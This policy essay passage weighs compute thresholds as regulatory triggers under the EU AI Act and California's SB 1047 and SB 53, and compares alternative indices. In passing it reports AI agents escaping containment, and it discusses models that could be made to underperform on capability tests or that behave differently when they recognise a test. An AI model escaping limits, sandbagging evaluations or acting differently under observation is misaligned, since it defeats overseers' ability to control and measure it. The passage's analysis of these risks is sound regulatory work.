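Heim and Koessler considered the AI Act largely consistent with their proposal. This is less clear when one considers each duty separately. Notification is a light burden. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is a heavier one, but it is the second stage that the compute filter is meant to trigger. The duty to reduce systemic risks depends on what the assessment finds, so a provider that finds little risk should have little to do, and to this extent compute only starts the inquiry.

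Classification itself has other consequences. The provider must protect the model and its hardware against theft, whatever the tests show. An open-source developer loses its exemptions from documenting its model for the authorities and for other companies. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks a provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

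Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so one with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of a year's sales. A company that crosses the threshold and complies with the duties pays no fine, but misjudging which side of the threshold a model is on could be expensive.

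So far the Commission has been more lenient than its powers require. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes official guidance under which the Commission starts with technical discussions with companies and uses its formal powers when those are not enough. But companies cannot count on future officials being as lenient, and campaigners want stricter enforcement. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "actively and early".

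The burden is also proportionally heavier for developers with smaller training budgets. If testing, security and paperwork cost $2 million, they add 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but nearly 30% to that of a $7 million one. The second premise, that the burden is light, is therefore roughly true for the largest developers but doubtful for a small company whose training run is just over 10^25 FLOP.

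Heim and Koessler also say that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. But the EU's AI Act set a lower threshold than the US order and attached more extensive requirements to it, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The right to rebut only partly makes up for this, since the company has to supply the evidence and comply while it waits for a decision.

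Under the EU's current rules, a single classification brings all the duties. The EU could separate them so that the compute threshold works more like a filter. A developer might have to notify the Commission and run a basic set of tests at 10^25 FLOP, and take on the remaining duties only if the tests gave cause for concern or the model reached a higher threshold.

The benefit of using the threshold as a filter is also uncertain. After several incidents in which AI agents escaped their intended limits, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The Commission says it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. Supporters of a filter want this kind of scrutiny, but officials hardly needed a count of operations to find OpenAI and Anthropic. The threshold is most useful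 for finding developers that nobody is watching yet. It also spares the legislature from naming companies in a statute, which would invite favouritism and miss newcomers.

### Whether compute should decide what may go ahead

Koessler and colleagues discuss "risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which an organization considers a risk acceptable and lets an activity proceed. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

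Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should not be a criterion for letting a dangerous activity proceed, because such a criterion should track the danger well and compute is too far removed from it. They would use compute to trigger scrutiny and some precautions, and capability tests to determine when further safety measures are necessary.

The second step of the argument is well supported, but the first is less secure because legislators do use poor proxies to forbid things when they have nothing better. A minimum driving age, for example, stops many people who would drive well. It is tolerable because testing maturity directly would be hard and the ban ends when a person reaches the minimum age. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what else a regulator could use when deciding.

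Developers can test a finished model before releasing it, and the results are a better basis for the release decision than training compute. A ban on releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would apply regardless of those results, just as Murgia was retired even though he had passed his examination.

Koessler and colleagues also count the start of a large training run among the high-stakes decisions, but their case is weaker here. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. Developers can test smaller models built the same way, or pause training and test the partly trained model, but forecasts from those tests may be wrong. Someone who believes that a large enough run could be catastrophic, like the supporters of the treaty Barnett discusses, might accept a limit on compute because compute is one of the few things a government can verify in advance. That argument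 would rest on the size of the possible loss and not on how well compute predicts it, so it would depend on the guess about very small probabilities that makes the cut-off rule hard to apply.

The EU and the two states allow a company to train and sell a model of any size, using any amount of compute, if it meets its duties. Their laws are therefore consistent with Koessler and colleagues' claim.

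### Newsom's objection

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

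Other laws can deal with risky settings, and Heim and Koessler say that most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all. A biased hiring program causes harm through how an employer uses it, so legislators should regulate that use whatever the size of the model. But regulating use does not help with a model that could teach someone to make a weapon, because its developer cannot know in advance who will use it.

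A law can also set a separate threshold for specialized models. Biden's order set one of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This answers the objection only for fields that legislators have already recognized as dangerous.

A dangerous large model should also not escape regulation just because a small one might be equally dangerous. Newsom's best point is that a threshold can create a false sense of security, since nobody tests the models it misses. But that is a better argument for adding a way to cover those models, as the EU did with its designation power, than for having no threshold.

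A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, which suggests he had objected to the severity of SB 1047's consequences rather than to any use of compute as an index.

### What could replace compute

An index used as a first filter should predict the harm, be available early, be something outsiders can check, and be hard to lower without also lowering the danger. No candidate index does well on all four criteria.

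| Index | Relation to harm | When the value is known | Who can check it | How a developer could lower it without reducing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak | Before training | Suppliers of chips | Use more efficient methods |
| Tested capabilities | Closer | Mostly after training | Testers with access to the model | Make the model do badly on the test |
| Number of users | Close for everyday harms, weak for misuse by a few people | After release | Regulators with access to company records | Distribute the model through other companies |
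| Revenue or spending | Weak | Yearly | Auditors | Move the work to a separate company |
| Estimated risk | Closest, if the estimate is right | After long study | Very few people | Make optimistic assumptions |

Tested capabilities are the most promising replacement for compute, since they are closer to the harm. But a model's failure at a dangerous task doesn't prove that it can't do the task, because the testers may have prompted it badly. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that testers fine-tune the model and give it the enhancements that users will have. Even then, tests may miss capabilities that later methods could bring out. For example, someone who tested GPT-4o in 2024 would have struggled to predict the results that OpenAI got from o1, which was probably the same model with further training.

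Measurement error can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the law applies to models that succeed at 50 or more of 100 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. If the developer may run three independent sets of tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about 35%. More tasks would reduce the error, but a good test of a dangerous skill can take experts months to design, and it loses its value once models have learned the answers.

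Developers have the most control over a model's test results and may want them to be low. A developer could train a model to avoid a particular kind of question without removing the underlying knowledge. Being tested may also change how a model behaves, though it does not change the number of operations used to train it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's responses sometimes included remarks that the situation looked like a test.

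Regulating by estimated risk would avoid the problem of proxies, but nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as precisely as aviation regulators require. Koessler and colleagues call such estimates highly unreliable and warn that a legal limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that companies and regulators use acceptable levels of risk to help set capability thresholds, instead of checking each model against those levels.

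Heim and Koessler also mention effective compute, which adjusts the count for better training methods. If methods have become three times as efficient, 10^25 operations count as 3 × 10^25. This would correct for drift only if regulators knew its rate. The published estimates in the previous section range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year, so after one year a training run of 10^25 operations might count as anything from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26.

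Combining indices works better than replacing one with another, but the result depends on whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". California uses "and" to join compute and revenue for its heavier duties, which spares small companies but misses a larger number of dangerous models. The EU in effect uses "or", since a model can qualify through compute or designation. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. "Or" is usually better for a first filter, because the second stage can release harmless models but doesn't examine those the filter missed.

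### Updating the line

Erben and colleagues propose in a Joint Research Centre study that the EU target the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission could apply a rule directly to, say, the 15 largest. That number would never go out of date, but a developer planning a training run would not know whether the rule would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors were about to release.

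A timetable is more predictable. The legislature could announce that the threshold will rise 4.5-fold every January, in line with past growth. Everyone could then plan years ahead, but if growth slowed to twofold a year, the threshold would be about 11 times too high after three years.

The Commission could instead set the figure each year at the compute of the fifteenth-largest model known to it, and apply it to training runs that begin the following year. Developers would know the rule before they started, and the figure would never be more than about two years behind. The current procedure is too slow to do this comfortably, because the compute used in the largest training runs could double during six months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council.

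How much a change in the threshold reduces legal certainty also depends on its direction. If the threshold rises, a company that budgeted for the duties and no longer has them loses little beyond what it has already spent. Lowering the threshold is harder on companies, because a developer may be halfway through training a model when it learns that the model will fall under the rule. The Commission could avoid most of this unfairness by exempting training runs already under way, but developers might then rush to start runs before the cutoff date.

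The Commission learns about models largely because their developers have to notify it. If it raises the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it will stop receiving notifications about the models in between, and it may not notice if they become dangerous. Aviation regulators similarly have little data on how safely pilots over 65 fly airliners, because the age limit keeps them from doing so. American drug regulators address gaps in evidence by requiring a company to keep collecting it after an accelerated approval. The EU could do something similar by keeping a short notification with basic test results at 10^25 and raising the threshold only for the more expensive duties. The Commission would then have the data to tell whether it had raised the threshold too far.
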